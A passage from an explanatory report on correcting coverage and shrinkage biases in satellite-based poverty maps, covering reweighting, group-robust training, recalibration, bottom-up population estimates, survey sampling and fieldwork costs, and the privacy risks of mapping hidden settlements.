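In the earlier example of the two lines, remote neighbourhoods were half the country but only 10 of the 100 clusters. Reweighting gives each remote cluster a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 and each accessible one a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56. The fitted line moves from 19 + 8b to 15 + 8b, the same line as when 50 of the clusters are remote. The map now overstates remote wealth by 5 points instead of 9, and understates accessible wealth by 5 points instead of 1.

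Reweighting doesn't change the order of the places, because the map still ranks them only by built-up area. The remote neighbourhood with a true wealth of 26 now scores 31, and the accessible one with a true wealth of 28 scores 23. A programme that pays the poorest 100 places would pay the same 100 as before. If a programme instead pays every place that scores below 30, reweighting would make more remote places eligible, but also some accessible places whose true wealth is above 30.

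The order can change only if the model has an input that tells the two groups apart. Suppose it has the marker for remote places from the earlier example, and the penalty that shrank the marker's effect. The weights then have the same effect as a balanced survey, and the model correctly predicts that the remote neighbourhood is poorer.

New inputs can make a large difference. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues identified 67% of the 25 poorest subdistricts using phone records alone, and about as many using satellite data alone. They identified far more by combining the two. Their measure depends only on the ranking, so the added data must have changed which subdistricts ranked poorest.

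Giving the model a marker for group membership also has a drawback. Rolf and colleagues found that it can make errors for a scarce group grow faster, probably because the model then has to learn the group's own features from very few examples.

### What large weights cost

With weights of 5 and 0.56, ten clusters carry half the total weight in the estimated starting value, so chance differences among those ten affect it much more. Statisticians express the loss of precision as an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 100² ÷ (90 × 0.56² + 10 × 5²), or about 36, so the 100 weighted clusters give an estimate about as precise as 36 equally weighted clusters would.

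If wealth typically varies by 12 points around each group's line, weighting raises the chance error in the starting value from 1.2 points to 2. That increase is worth accepting to remove 4 points of error in remote places. In this example, weighting lowers the national error as long as the gap between the two lines is more than a third of the scatter around them. The added chance error grows quickly as remote clusters become scarcer.

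| Remote clusters out of 100 | Weight of each remote cluster | Weight of each accessible cluster | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.67 | 75 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.56 | 36 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.53 | 19 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.51 | 4 |
| 0 | undefined | – | – |

In the last row the weight would be 0.5 ÷ 0, so researchers can't weight a kind of place that has no labels. They could group unsurveyed hamlets with remote villages and give the villages more weight, but that assumes wealth looks the same from above in both, and they can't check that with the survey.

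Rolf and colleagues also prove that a better sample usually works better than weighting. For almost any combination of sample and weights, dividing the same number of interviews differently among groups gives the same estimate on average with less chance error. In their experiments, weighting helped most when one group was nearly absent from the training data, and the benefit shrank as the mix improved. Weighting made little difference for records of online students or census data on incomes, and it increased the error for book reviews.

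### Weights from a bad count

The weights also depend on γ, which has to come from a population count. Láng-Ritter and colleagues found that population maps put far too few people at rural reservoir sites. The table shows how shortfalls of that size would change the two-line example if the count missed only remote people.

| Remote people missing from the count | Apparent remote share of the population | Weight of each remote cluster | Overstatement of remote wealth |
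|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 points |
| 32% (WorldPop for 2010) | 40% | 4.0 | 6.0 points |
| 53% (WorldPop, all years) | 32% | 3.2 | 6.8 points |
| 84% (GHS-POP) | 14% | 1.4 | 8.6 points |
| No weighting at all | – | 1 | 9.0 points |

Reweighting removes 2.2 points of the error instead of 4 with WorldPop's overall shortfall, and almost none with GHS-POP's shortfall. Counting places instead of people would avoid this problem only if the list of places were complete, and settlement lists tend to have gaps in the same remote areas.

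The DHS's sampling weights can't correct for places missing from the census list, because they make the sample match that list.

### Training for the worst-predicted group

Without a population count, researchers can instead train the model to minimise the error of whichever group it currently predicts worst, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. In the two-line example, the systematic squared errors are (c − 10)² for remote places and (c − 20)² for accessible ones. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at c = 15. This gives the same map as perfect weights, without using the fact that half the country is remote.

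The worst-predicted group may not be the one the survey neglected, though. Suppose accessible neighbourhoods are more varied, which adds 60 to their average squared error whatever the model does. The two groups' errors are then equal at c = 18, and the map overstates remote wealth by 8 points, which is hardly better than with no correction.

In Rolf and colleagues' two image datasets, worst-group training reduced errors within groups more than reweighting did, and it sometimes lowered the overall error too. It did worse on poverty, where Crasto and Rolf compared methods using the PovertyMap benchmark from *WILDS* (2020). In the worse of the urban and rural groups, the correlation was 0.41 with worst-group training and 0.45 with ordinary training. The gap is within the margin of error, so the method may not have done harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Three other methods designed to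 make a model work equally well across groups scored between 0.37 and 0.41.

One likely reason reweighting helps little is that rural clusters are not scarce in these surveys. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses a related set of 7,535 clusters, of which 4,871 are rural. If rural wealth is harder to see from above, extra weight on rural examples can't do much. Adding each place's coordinates helped more, raising the worse group's correlation to 0.53 without treating groups differently. The benchmark also tests on held-out countries, which is hard for any method that only rebalances the training countries.

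Worst-group training did help on another of Crasto and Rolf's datasets, where the task was to identify land use from satellite images and the groups were continents. Accuracy on the worst continent rose from 47.6% to 50.0%, while average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 65.0%.

*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* applies a similar idea to uncertainty. It keeps the wealth scores and puts a range around each one, set so that the ranges contain the true value often enough in both towns and the countryside. An official could then see when a village's score is unreliable, but the method needs surveyed places from each group to set the ranges.

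### Adjusting scores or cut-offs by group

In their ten-country study, Aiken and colleagues tested two kinds of recalibration, both of which treat urban and rural places separately.

Mean recalibration adds a fixed number to every score in a group so that the group's average matches the survey's. In the two-line example, researchers would subtract 9 points from every remote place and add 1 to every accessible one. That makes every score correct, so the places are also in the right order. It works better than reweighting here because it uses the group label of every place on the map. However, the adjustments are estimated from the survey, and with only ten remote clusters and a scatter of 12 points, the remote adjustment could easily be off by 4 points.

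In the ten countries, mean recalibration often brought the rural share of aid closer to the survey's. It barely changed the maps' accuracy, raising R² by at most 0.02. It moved aid toward rural areas in every country, because it lowers rural scores and raises urban ones. This shift was in the right direction where shrinkage had made rural areas look too rich. In the Philippines and the United States, where the map was already missing the urban poor, it made the misallocation worse. In Mexico, it gave rural areas too much aid.

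The other method sets a separate cut-off for each group. According to the training survey in the Philippines, about 90% of the poorest fifth of places are rural, so the programme gives 90% of its grants to the lowest-scoring rural places and the rest to the lowest-scoring urban places. After this adjustment, the rural share of aid was statistically indistinguishable from the survey's in all ten countries.

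This result is less impressive than it sounds. Aiken and colleagues note that it is to be expected, because they split each survey at random and so tested on places that resembled the training places. The numbers are also small. In each Philippine test, the map chose about 61 of about 300 clusters. According to the survey, about six of the 61 should have been urban, and the uncorrected map chose about four. Separate cut-offs fix that difference of two, but they don't improve the ranking among rural clusters, where most of the mistakes were.

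Both methods failed when the researchers had to use the satellite images to predict which places were urban. The predictions were good, with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.99, but they probably added little new information because they came from the same images as the wealth scores. Wrong labels can also distort the scores. In the two-line example, a remote place mislabeled as accessible would have its score raised by 1 point instead of lowered by 9, so the map would overstate its wealth by 10 points.

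An agency could take its urban and rural labels from an existing map of urban areas, an option that Aiken and colleagues leave to future work. The map would need to use the same definitions as the survey, and definitions vary by country. Mexico calls a municipality rural if most of its people live in communities of fewer than 2,500, while a rural area in the American data can contain a town of nearly 20,000. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, a newer method that corrects poverty predictions in ten African countries, still takes its urban and rural labels from the survey data.

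Separate cut-offs also carry over the survey's coverage bias. Suppose 30% of remote places and 10% of accessible ones are poor, and each group is half the country, so 75% of poor places are remote. A survey with 10 remote clusters and 90 accessible ones would find about 3 poor remote clusters and 9 poor accessible ones, and cut-offs based on it would send only 25% of the grants to remote places. Weighting each remote cluster by 5 and each accessible one by 0.56 would restore the remote share to 75%. If the population count used to set the weights misses 53% of remote people, that share would be about 59%.

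### Undoing shrinkage

Shrinkage toward the mean remains even when the survey covers everyone, so it needs a different correction. In a 2025 study of satellite-based wealth estimates for Africa, Pettersson and colleagues tested two corrections that need no new interviews.

The simpler one is linear. Researchers set aside some surveyed clusters during training, predict their wealth, and fit a line that gives the prediction as k × true wealth + m. They then reverse the line for every place on the map:

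corrected wealth = (prediction − m) ÷ k

Suppose true wealth averages 33 and follows a bell curve with a variance of 300, and the model explains 75% of that variance. Then k is 0.75 and m is 8.25. Places with a true wealth of 13 get an average prediction of 18, and the formula turns 18 back into 13.

The other correction uses Tweedie's formula, a statistical result from 1956. It assumes that the errors follow a bell curve of the same width everywhere, but it does not assume a straight line. Researchers estimate the variance of the errors and draw a smooth curve of how many places have each predicted value. They then move each prediction away from the crowded part of the curve by the error variance times the slope of the curve's logarithm. In the example, the error variance is 75 and that slope at 18 is 15 ÷ 225, so the prediction moves 5 points, again to 13. The two corrections agree when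 the distribution of predictions is a bell curve and differ when it is lopsided.

The published formula adds this term and then divides by k, but Pettersson and colleagues set k to 1 in their tests, so the division has no effect. Adding the term would move the prediction from 18 to 23, closer to the mean. The improvements they report therefore imply that they subtracted it.

One test of the corrections used about 69,000 DHS clusters, with wealth on a scale from 0 to 100. The Tweedie correction raised the slope between predicted and surveyed district averages from 0.83 to 0.90, where 1 means no shrinkage, and cut the average error from 2.67 points to 2.39. In districts with at least 100 clusters, the slope reached 0.99.

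Penalizing the model during training for its largest average error in any fifth of the wealth distribution removed almost all of the shrinkage, but R² fell from about 0.75 to between 0.67 and 0.70.

These corrections suit averages over many places better than decisions about one village. In the example, places with a prediction of 18 have an average wealth of 18. Lowering those predictions to 13 makes the typical estimate for a single place worse, though it improves the average for a poor district. The same problem arises with a fixed cut-off. If a programme pays every place with wealth below 15, about 15% of places should qualify, but the original map would select 12% and the corrected one 18%.

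Both corrections do little to help a programme that pays the poorest 100 places. They depend only on the prediction, so places keep the same order, except perhaps where the curve has several bumps. A separate correction for each province could change the order. In the earlier example of two provinces, where the models explained 60% and 30% of the variation, dividing by 0.6 in one and 0.3 in the other would again give equally poor villages the same score on average. But it would make the random errors in the second province more than three times as large, and it would need surveyed clusters in both provinces.

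The values of k and m come from surveyed clusters that have the same gaps as the training data. In the two-line example, the model predicts the same range of scores for remote and accessible places, so a single correction for the whole country would overestimate the wealth of remote places by 9 points on average. Pettersson and colleagues warn that their methods address only shrinkage and that users should not treat the corrected predictions as fully unbiased.

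Prediction-powered inference can correct other biases too. Researchers survey some new places, measure the model's average error there, and subtract it from the average of all the predictions. Pettersson and colleagues compared this method with their own Tweedie correction for estimating differences in wealth between places with and without aid projects. With 10% of the places newly surveyed, prediction-powered inference had an average error of 0.73 points, compared with 0.57 for the Tweedie correction and 0.69 for no correction. With more new data, it became the most accurate of the three.

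### When poor people are less likely to be in the survey

Weighting by remoteness assumes that the remote places in the survey resemble the remote places missing from it. This assumption fails if interviewers skip the poorest villages or if poor households are less likely to answer. *Data Fusion for High-Resolution Estimation* (Guan, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for that situation, which combines a detailed but biased survey with a reliable total for a larger area.

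The method assumes that, among people of the same age, education and so on, having the outcome of interest changes the chance of responding by a constant factor. Suppose a survey finds that 20% of people are poor in district A and 50% in district B, which are the same size, and a reliable source gives 50% for the two together. If poor people were half as likely to respond as others, the true odds of being poor are twice the survey's. The odds in A go from 1:4 to 1:2, or 33%, and in B from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67%. These average 50%, so a factor of two fits. Researchers can then apply the same factor to districts the reliable source doesn't cover, where a survey figure of 10% would become 18%.

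Guan and colleagues tested this on an online US Census Bureau survey. They used the true average for 23 eastern states to correct the estimates for every state. The table shows the average error for two outcomes, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Survey alone | Eastern average applied to every state | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccination | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Enrolment in Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes | 13 | 4 | 3 |

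For a third outcome, enrolment in food assistance, the survey was already accurate to about one point, and the correction did no harm.

A poverty survey would be a harder case than the American survey, which had at least 38,000 responses in each two-week period and a census that gave the age, education and other characteristics of the whole population. Guan and colleagues also assume that every kind of person has some chance of being surveyed. Hamlets that no interviewer could have reached violate that assumption, and no weight can be calculated for them.

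Even with these assumptions, the data may not be enough to determine the true population. Guan and colleagues choose the possible population that is closest to the survey and still matches the reliable total. Their confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for a wrong assumption about who responds. Other researchers they cite, including the economist Charles Manski, instead calculate the lowest and highest values that the data allow.

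When a survey misses some places, the range of possible poverty rates is simple to calculate. Suppose a survey covers 90% of a district's villages and finds that 35% of them are poor. If none of the missing villages are poor, the true rate is 31.5%, and if all of them are, it is 41.5%. A neighbouring district with complete coverage and a rate of 40% could therefore be richer or poorer. More interviews in the villages already covered would not narrow the range, because its width equals the share of villages that are missing.

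Officials also need to know what share of the district the survey missed. If their settlement list omits 53% of the missing villages, they will think the survey missed only 5% of the district. Their range for its poverty rate will then run from 33% to 38%, and they will wrongly conclude that the neighbouring district must be poorer.

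## Can better population data and surveys fill the gaps?

Reweighting and recalibration can't help a hamlet that is on no list and that no interviewer has visited. Helping it takes new information, either from more interviews or from population data outside the training set (ancillary population data). Census totals alone won't supply it. In *From Missing Censuses to Smarter Decisions* (WorldPop, 2026), Andrew Tatem says that the latest round of censuses left out about a third of the world's population. Tatem is part of WorldPop, the University of Southampton group behind one of the main population maps.

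### Dividing a census, or building up from a sample

The five maps that missed so many people at the reservoir sites are all top-down maps, which divide census totals among grid cells. Thomson, Rhoda and colleagues point out that top-down maps are least accurate in the countries that most need a better count, because the maps can only divide the existing census totals.

A bottom-up population map needs no national census. Field staff count everyone in a sample of small areas, and a statistical model uses those counts to estimate the population everywhere else. *Spatially disaggregated population estimates* (Wardrop, Jochem and colleagues, 2018) reviews early work of this kind, and *Advances in small area population estimation* (Tatem, Boo and colleagues, 2026) covers later research.

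*Census-independent population mapping in northern Nigeria* describes how the counting works. In the first round, researchers chose 100 random points on a map of settlements, 50 each in Kano and Kaduna states. Around each point they drew a zone of 25 to 50 homes, with edges that followed roads so that field staff could recognise them. Staff from eHealth Africa, a local non-profit, visited every building and recorded how many people lived there. This cost about $600 per zone. Researchers then divided the number of residents by the zone's settled area to get its population density.

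The model then learns how density varies with the type of settlement, the region and other features available for the whole country. A cell's estimated population is its settled area, or its number of buildings, multiplied by the estimated density. Where a district has no counted zones, the model uses data from similar settlements elsewhere. Bayesian models, a common choice, also give a range of likely values for each cell.

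To save money, researchers have begun using existing counts, such as unfinished censuses, mosquito-net campaigns and the household lists that survey staff draw up before interviewing. These counts need correcting. Families may overstate their size to get more nets. Household surveys choose areas in proportion to population, so crowded areas appear too often. Suppose half of a region's areas have 50 people and half have 250. The survey is five times as likely to choose a crowded area, so the average area in the sample has about 217 people, while the true average is 150. Tatem and colleagues cite a simulation study in which weighting the areas removed this bias.

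Bottom-up models avoid one weakness of the top-down method. In the Namibian simulation, WorldPop's model underestimated slum populations because it learned from densities averaged over whole census areas. A bottom-up model learns from areas of a few hectares, so a crowded slum can appear in its data at its real density if staff have counted some slums.

Top-down and bottom-up population maps both usually depend on a map of buildings, and gaps in that map cause different errors in each. Suppose a district has 8,000 people in a town and 2,000 in hamlets, with five people in every building. The census missed 500 people in the hamlets. The building map shows 95% of the town's buildings and 40% of the hamlets'. The top-down map divides the census total equally among the mapped buildings, and the bottom-up map assigns five people to each.

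| | True population | Top-down map | Bottom-up map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 8,000 | 8,600 | 7,600 |
| Hamlets | 2,000 | 900 | 800 |
| District | 10,000 | 9,500 | 8,400 |

The top-down map places people from the hamlets in the town, and the bottom-up map leaves them out. Field counts could correct the bottom-up map's total for the hamlets. Staff would find 12.5 people per mapped building there, and the model could use that figure for hamlets. But it would still put nobody in a hamlet with no mapped buildings. In the Nigerian study, field staff could not have found such a hamlet by chance, because the researchers drew their sample points from the settlement map.

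Zambia provides the best check across a whole country. Researchers made bottom-up population estimates for 2019, and Zambia held a census in 2022. Tatem and colleagues report a correlation above 0.95 between the two for both wards and districts, although the estimates tended to be higher than the census counts. Much of the excess disappeared when the researchers compared only places where the census had found homes, so the model had probably put people in shops, schools and other buildings where nobody lives. The excess is more serious than it looks because Zambia's population was growing, so the 2019 estimates should have been lower than the 2022 counts. The high correlation also doesn't rule out large errors in small settlements, because each ward total combines many settlements.

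The statistical offices of Burkina Faso, Mali, Papua New Guinea and South Sudan have adopted bottom-up population estimates for national planning, and Colombia's has used them to fill gaps in its census. In a test on artificial data drawn from Colombia's 2018 census, a machine-learning model did best when the sample was complete and unbiased. Bayesian models did best when the sample was coarse or biased, and in sparsely populated regions, so they are the safer choice for remote places.

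### Using the counts in an aid map

Better population data can help an aid agency complete its list of places. Building maps can add settlements that a census list or gazetteer lacks, and in northern Nigeria more complete settlement data was associated with wider vaccination. But anything satellites can't see will still be missing. Tree cover hides many houses in Papua New Guinea, and the settlement maps used in *Estimating small area population from health intervention campaign surveys* (Nnanatu, Bonnie and colleagues, 2025) were only partly complete, even though the team included staff of the national statistical office. Open building maps also leave out some conflict areas. Nomads and people who have recently fled their homes may not be in any mapped building, and Tatem and colleagues note that most of these population models don't capture such movements. At the end of 2023, 117.3 million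 people worldwide were forcibly displaced.

Population counts are also used to weight the cells in a ward's average and the under-covered clusters in training. The evidence that bottom-up counts improve these weights is indirect. The Zambian check suggests that ward totals are good, but a ward's wealth score depends on how people are distributed across its cells, and the estimates become less certain as the area gets smaller. Tatem also warns that differences between building maps can significantly change the population estimates and the decisions based on them.

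Drawing survey samples from a grid avoids relying on an outdated census list. Planners choose grid cells instead of census areas, in proportion to their estimated population, and field teams find the chosen cells with satellite images. By 2020, Thomson, Rhoda and colleagues had found 43 surveys in 29 countries that used grid samples, mostly because the census was old or missing.

The most informative trial took place in Kathmandu and is described in *Addressing Unintentional Exclusion of Vulnerable and Mobile Households in Traditional Surveys*. The researchers drew 60 clusters from WorldPop's grid and split them at random between two designs. One half followed the standard survey procedure, with weeks between listing the households and interviewing a sample. In the other half, interviewers listed and questioned every household in a much smaller area on the same day. In the same-day half,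 61 of the 599 households interviewed fell outside the standard definition of a household, compared with 3 of 581 in the standard half.

Both halves of the experiment used the same grid, so this large improvement came from the way interviewers listed households. The experiment can't show that a grid finds people whom a census list misses. With the same-day design, fewer households responded (88% against 97%), and a simulation of rural Namibia found that planners would need nearly twice as many same-day clusters to get the same precision.

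Grids can also leave out small places or show people where nobody lives. In 13 surveys from 2014–15, planners excluded every square kilometre with fewer than 250 estimated residents to make the fieldwork easier, which would have removed many hamlets. In Hanoi, the researchers replaced any cluster that had no homes in it, and they had to replace nine to get a sample of 20.

The estimates can still be used to set budgets. If the best estimate for a district is 40,000 people and the likely range is 32,000 to 50,000, an agency that promises $10 to each resident can set aside $500,000 and be fairly sure of having enough. Tatem and colleagues describe the same approach for ordering vaccines. The range reflects only the uncertainty included in the model, so it may be too narrow if staff never counted a certain kind of settlement. Governments may also refuse to use the figure, because population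 numbers affect a region's funding and seats in parliament, and officials are wary of estimates that contradict their own projections.

### Where should the next cluster go?

Suppose a ministry can pay for 50 more survey clusters to improve its poverty map. It could spread them evenly, put extra ones in remote places, or put them where the model's predictions are least certain.

Collecting data where the model is uncertain is a standard approach in machine learning, but it didn't improve poverty predictions in Togo. In *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*, Soman, Aiken and colleagues (2022) matched phone records to a 2018 survey of consumption in 4,595 households. They set aside a quarter of the households for testing and treated the rest as not yet interviewed. They then added households to the training data in rounds, retraining the model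 each time, and ran each strategy 50 times.

None of five strategies for choosing households was noticeably better than choosing them at random. One favoured households on which the model's decision trees disagreed most. It raised precision by about one percent but lowered recall. Another favoured households that had close to a 50% chance of being poor. The other three favoured the regions where the model was doing worst, judged by accuracy, squared error or how far it under-selected the region for aid. Even these three hardly changed the gaps between regions.

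The result is encouraging for countries with a good national survey, because it suggests that an ordinary random sample is close to the best training data for this kind of model. It is less informative about places missing from the data. Every household in the experiment came from a survey that had already covered the country, and the groups were large regions, so no strategy could have found a neglected hamlet. Soman and colleagues also assumed that every interview cost the same, which is reasonable for phone surveys but not for visits to remote villages.

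In their 2025 study of data collection, Betti and colleagues started with 500 soil measurements from two of Togo's five regions and 2,000 consumption figures from ten of India's 28 states. They made it more expensive to add a cluster in a new region or state than in one the survey had already covered. The table shows how much of the variation across the whole country (R²) a satellite model explained once each strategy's budget was spent.

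| How the extra money was spent | Togo soil, budget 100 | Togo soil, budget 1,000 | India consumption, budget 1,000 | India consumption, budget 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra data | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| More clusters in regions already surveyed | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| As many clusters as possible | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Random clusters, whatever their cost | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
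| Balanced across regions or states | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Balanced across types of satellite image | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Buying as many clusters as the budget allowed was usually a mistake. Random clusters did better in all four columns, even though the same budget paid for fewer of them. The balanced strategies were often best, but their lead over random clusters was usually within the margin of error, and they did worse than random clusters in India with a budget of 1,000. The gain also shrank as distant regions became more expensive.

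To decide how many clusters a remote group should get, one can use the formula by which Betti and colleagues score a sample. Leaving out a term for total sample size, the score to minimise is

expected error = Σ (γ ÷ √n)

where γ is a group's share of the country and n is the number of clusters it gets. For a fixed budget, the best n for each group is proportional to (γ ÷ cost per cluster) raised to the power 2/3. Suppose 20% of places are remote. If clusters cost the same everywhere, remote places should get 28% of them. If a remote cluster costs twice as much, their share falls to 20%, and if it costs five times as much, to 12%.

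A planner who wants the best average accuracy would oversample remote places when they are cheap to reach and undersample them when they are expensive. An agency that wants to avoid missing the remote poor needs a different goal, such as a minimum number of survey clusters for every kind of place. Even then, it may not know where to send interviewers. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) notes that planners often can't tell which group someone belongs to until they have paid to sample them.

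Uncertainty is more useful for deciding which places to check before paying them. Pettersson and colleagues tested this by simulating aid in 17 countries, where the satellite model classified the clear cases and survey teams visited the uncertain ones. The poorest quarter of neighbourhoods were eligible, and the whole budget was just enough to survey every neighbourhood once.

With that budget, surveying everywhere would leave no money for aid, and dividing the money equally would give three quarters of it to ineligible neighbourhoods. The mixed method delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood, on average, than either alternative, whether the programme had to reach all of the eligible neighbourhoods or could miss up to 30% of them.

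The method uses a local survey to measure the model's typical error. If the survey misses a kind of place, the model can give wrong estimates there with high confidence, as it did for remote neighbourhoods in the two-line example. Pettersson and colleagues recommend a small, recent survey in every region where a programme operates, which would reveal this error if it included remote places.

### Is remote fieldwork too expensive?

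Brenzel, Saxenian and colleagues (2026), in *Cost of immunization coverage surveys in low- and middle-income countries*, collected budgets for 33 national vaccination surveys, nearly 80% of them in Africa. The median budget was $1,135 per cluster and about $300,000 per survey. They could not get the DHS's budgets, which are confidential. A survey with a long questionnaire on household wealth would probably cost more.

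Surveying a remote cluster costs more than surveying a typical one, but the best breakdown suggests the difference can be modest. In *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, Pettersson and Sisouphanthong calculated that adding a village to a 2002–03 survey in Laos cost $149 in rural areas and $95 in towns, plus $24 for each household interviewed. With 15 households per village, the totals were $509 and $455, a difference of 12%. Interviewers stayed in each village for a month, so travel was a smaller part of the cost than in most surveys. The rural average also does not show the higher cost of villages that staff could reach only by walking for several days.

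Interviewing fewer households in each village would pay for more villages. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong give the most efficient number for estimating an average as

households per village = √(C₁ ÷ C₂ × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

where C₁ is the cost of adding a village, C₂ is the cost of adding a household, and ρ measures how alike neighbours are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). For many social and economic measures ρ is above 0.1, and sometimes 0.2 or 0.3. With ρ at 0.2, the best number in rural Laos is 5. A village would then cost $269, so the same money would cover nearly twice as many villages. Each village's average would be less exact, which matters to a mapmaker who uses it as a label, but the model would see more kinds of place.

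The extra cost is small compared with the aid itself. The imaginary survey in the section on detecting bias had 6 clusters in remote hamlets when it should have had 20. The missing 14 would cost about $16,000 at the median price, and about $79,000 at five times that price. The cash programme in Bangladesh paid out roughly $6.6 million. But where fighting keeps interviewers away, a larger budget doesn't help, and an agency may have to rely on people who already live there.

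### Who might use a map of hidden people?

Some people are missing from the data because they don't want officials to find them. The Hanoi survey took place soon after a government campaign to evict illegal occupants, who had good reason not to talk to someone making a list of homes. Tatem and colleagues warn that detailed population maps could expose vulnerable groups to surveillance. They recommend getting approval from an independent ethics board, removing identifying details and publishing only totals.

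A map that shows 60 people in a forest clearing can lead an army or a landowner to them, even without their names. Publishing coarser figures protects a small settlement better than removing names does, and its residents can still receive aid. If a programme pays by ward, the agency can count them toward the ward's population and wealth score without releasing the figures for each grid cell. Outsiders then couldn't check the map for missing places, so the agency should let an independent reviewer see the details. The residents should also have a say, since they know better than the agency whether being counted is worth the risk.

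### Will maps replace the surveys they need?

Maps look like a cheap substitute for surveys, which may tempt governments and donors to stop paying for fieldwork. Brenzel and colleagues report that development aid for health recently fell by 23%, which adds to the pressure to save money. It is less clear whether maps have already led to cuts in survey funding. The cancellation of the DHS contract was part of wider cuts to aid, and maps played no evident part in it.

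The danger is greater in the future, because if surveys like the DHS ended, the maps would get worse without anyone noticing. The DHS supplies the wealth labels for most poverty maps, and some population maps now use household lists from similar surveys. Researchers would also lose the means to check the maps. They could test Zambia's population estimates only because the country later held a census. *Small area population denominators for improved disease surveillance and response* argues that models should not replace censuses and surveys, which also collect information that satellite images cannot provide.

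Doing without household surveys would save little compared with the cost of reducing poverty. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that reducing extreme poverty to 1% in each of 34 countries would take $211 billion a year in cash transfers, even with payments based on detailed household data. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) cost the United States about $47 million a year.
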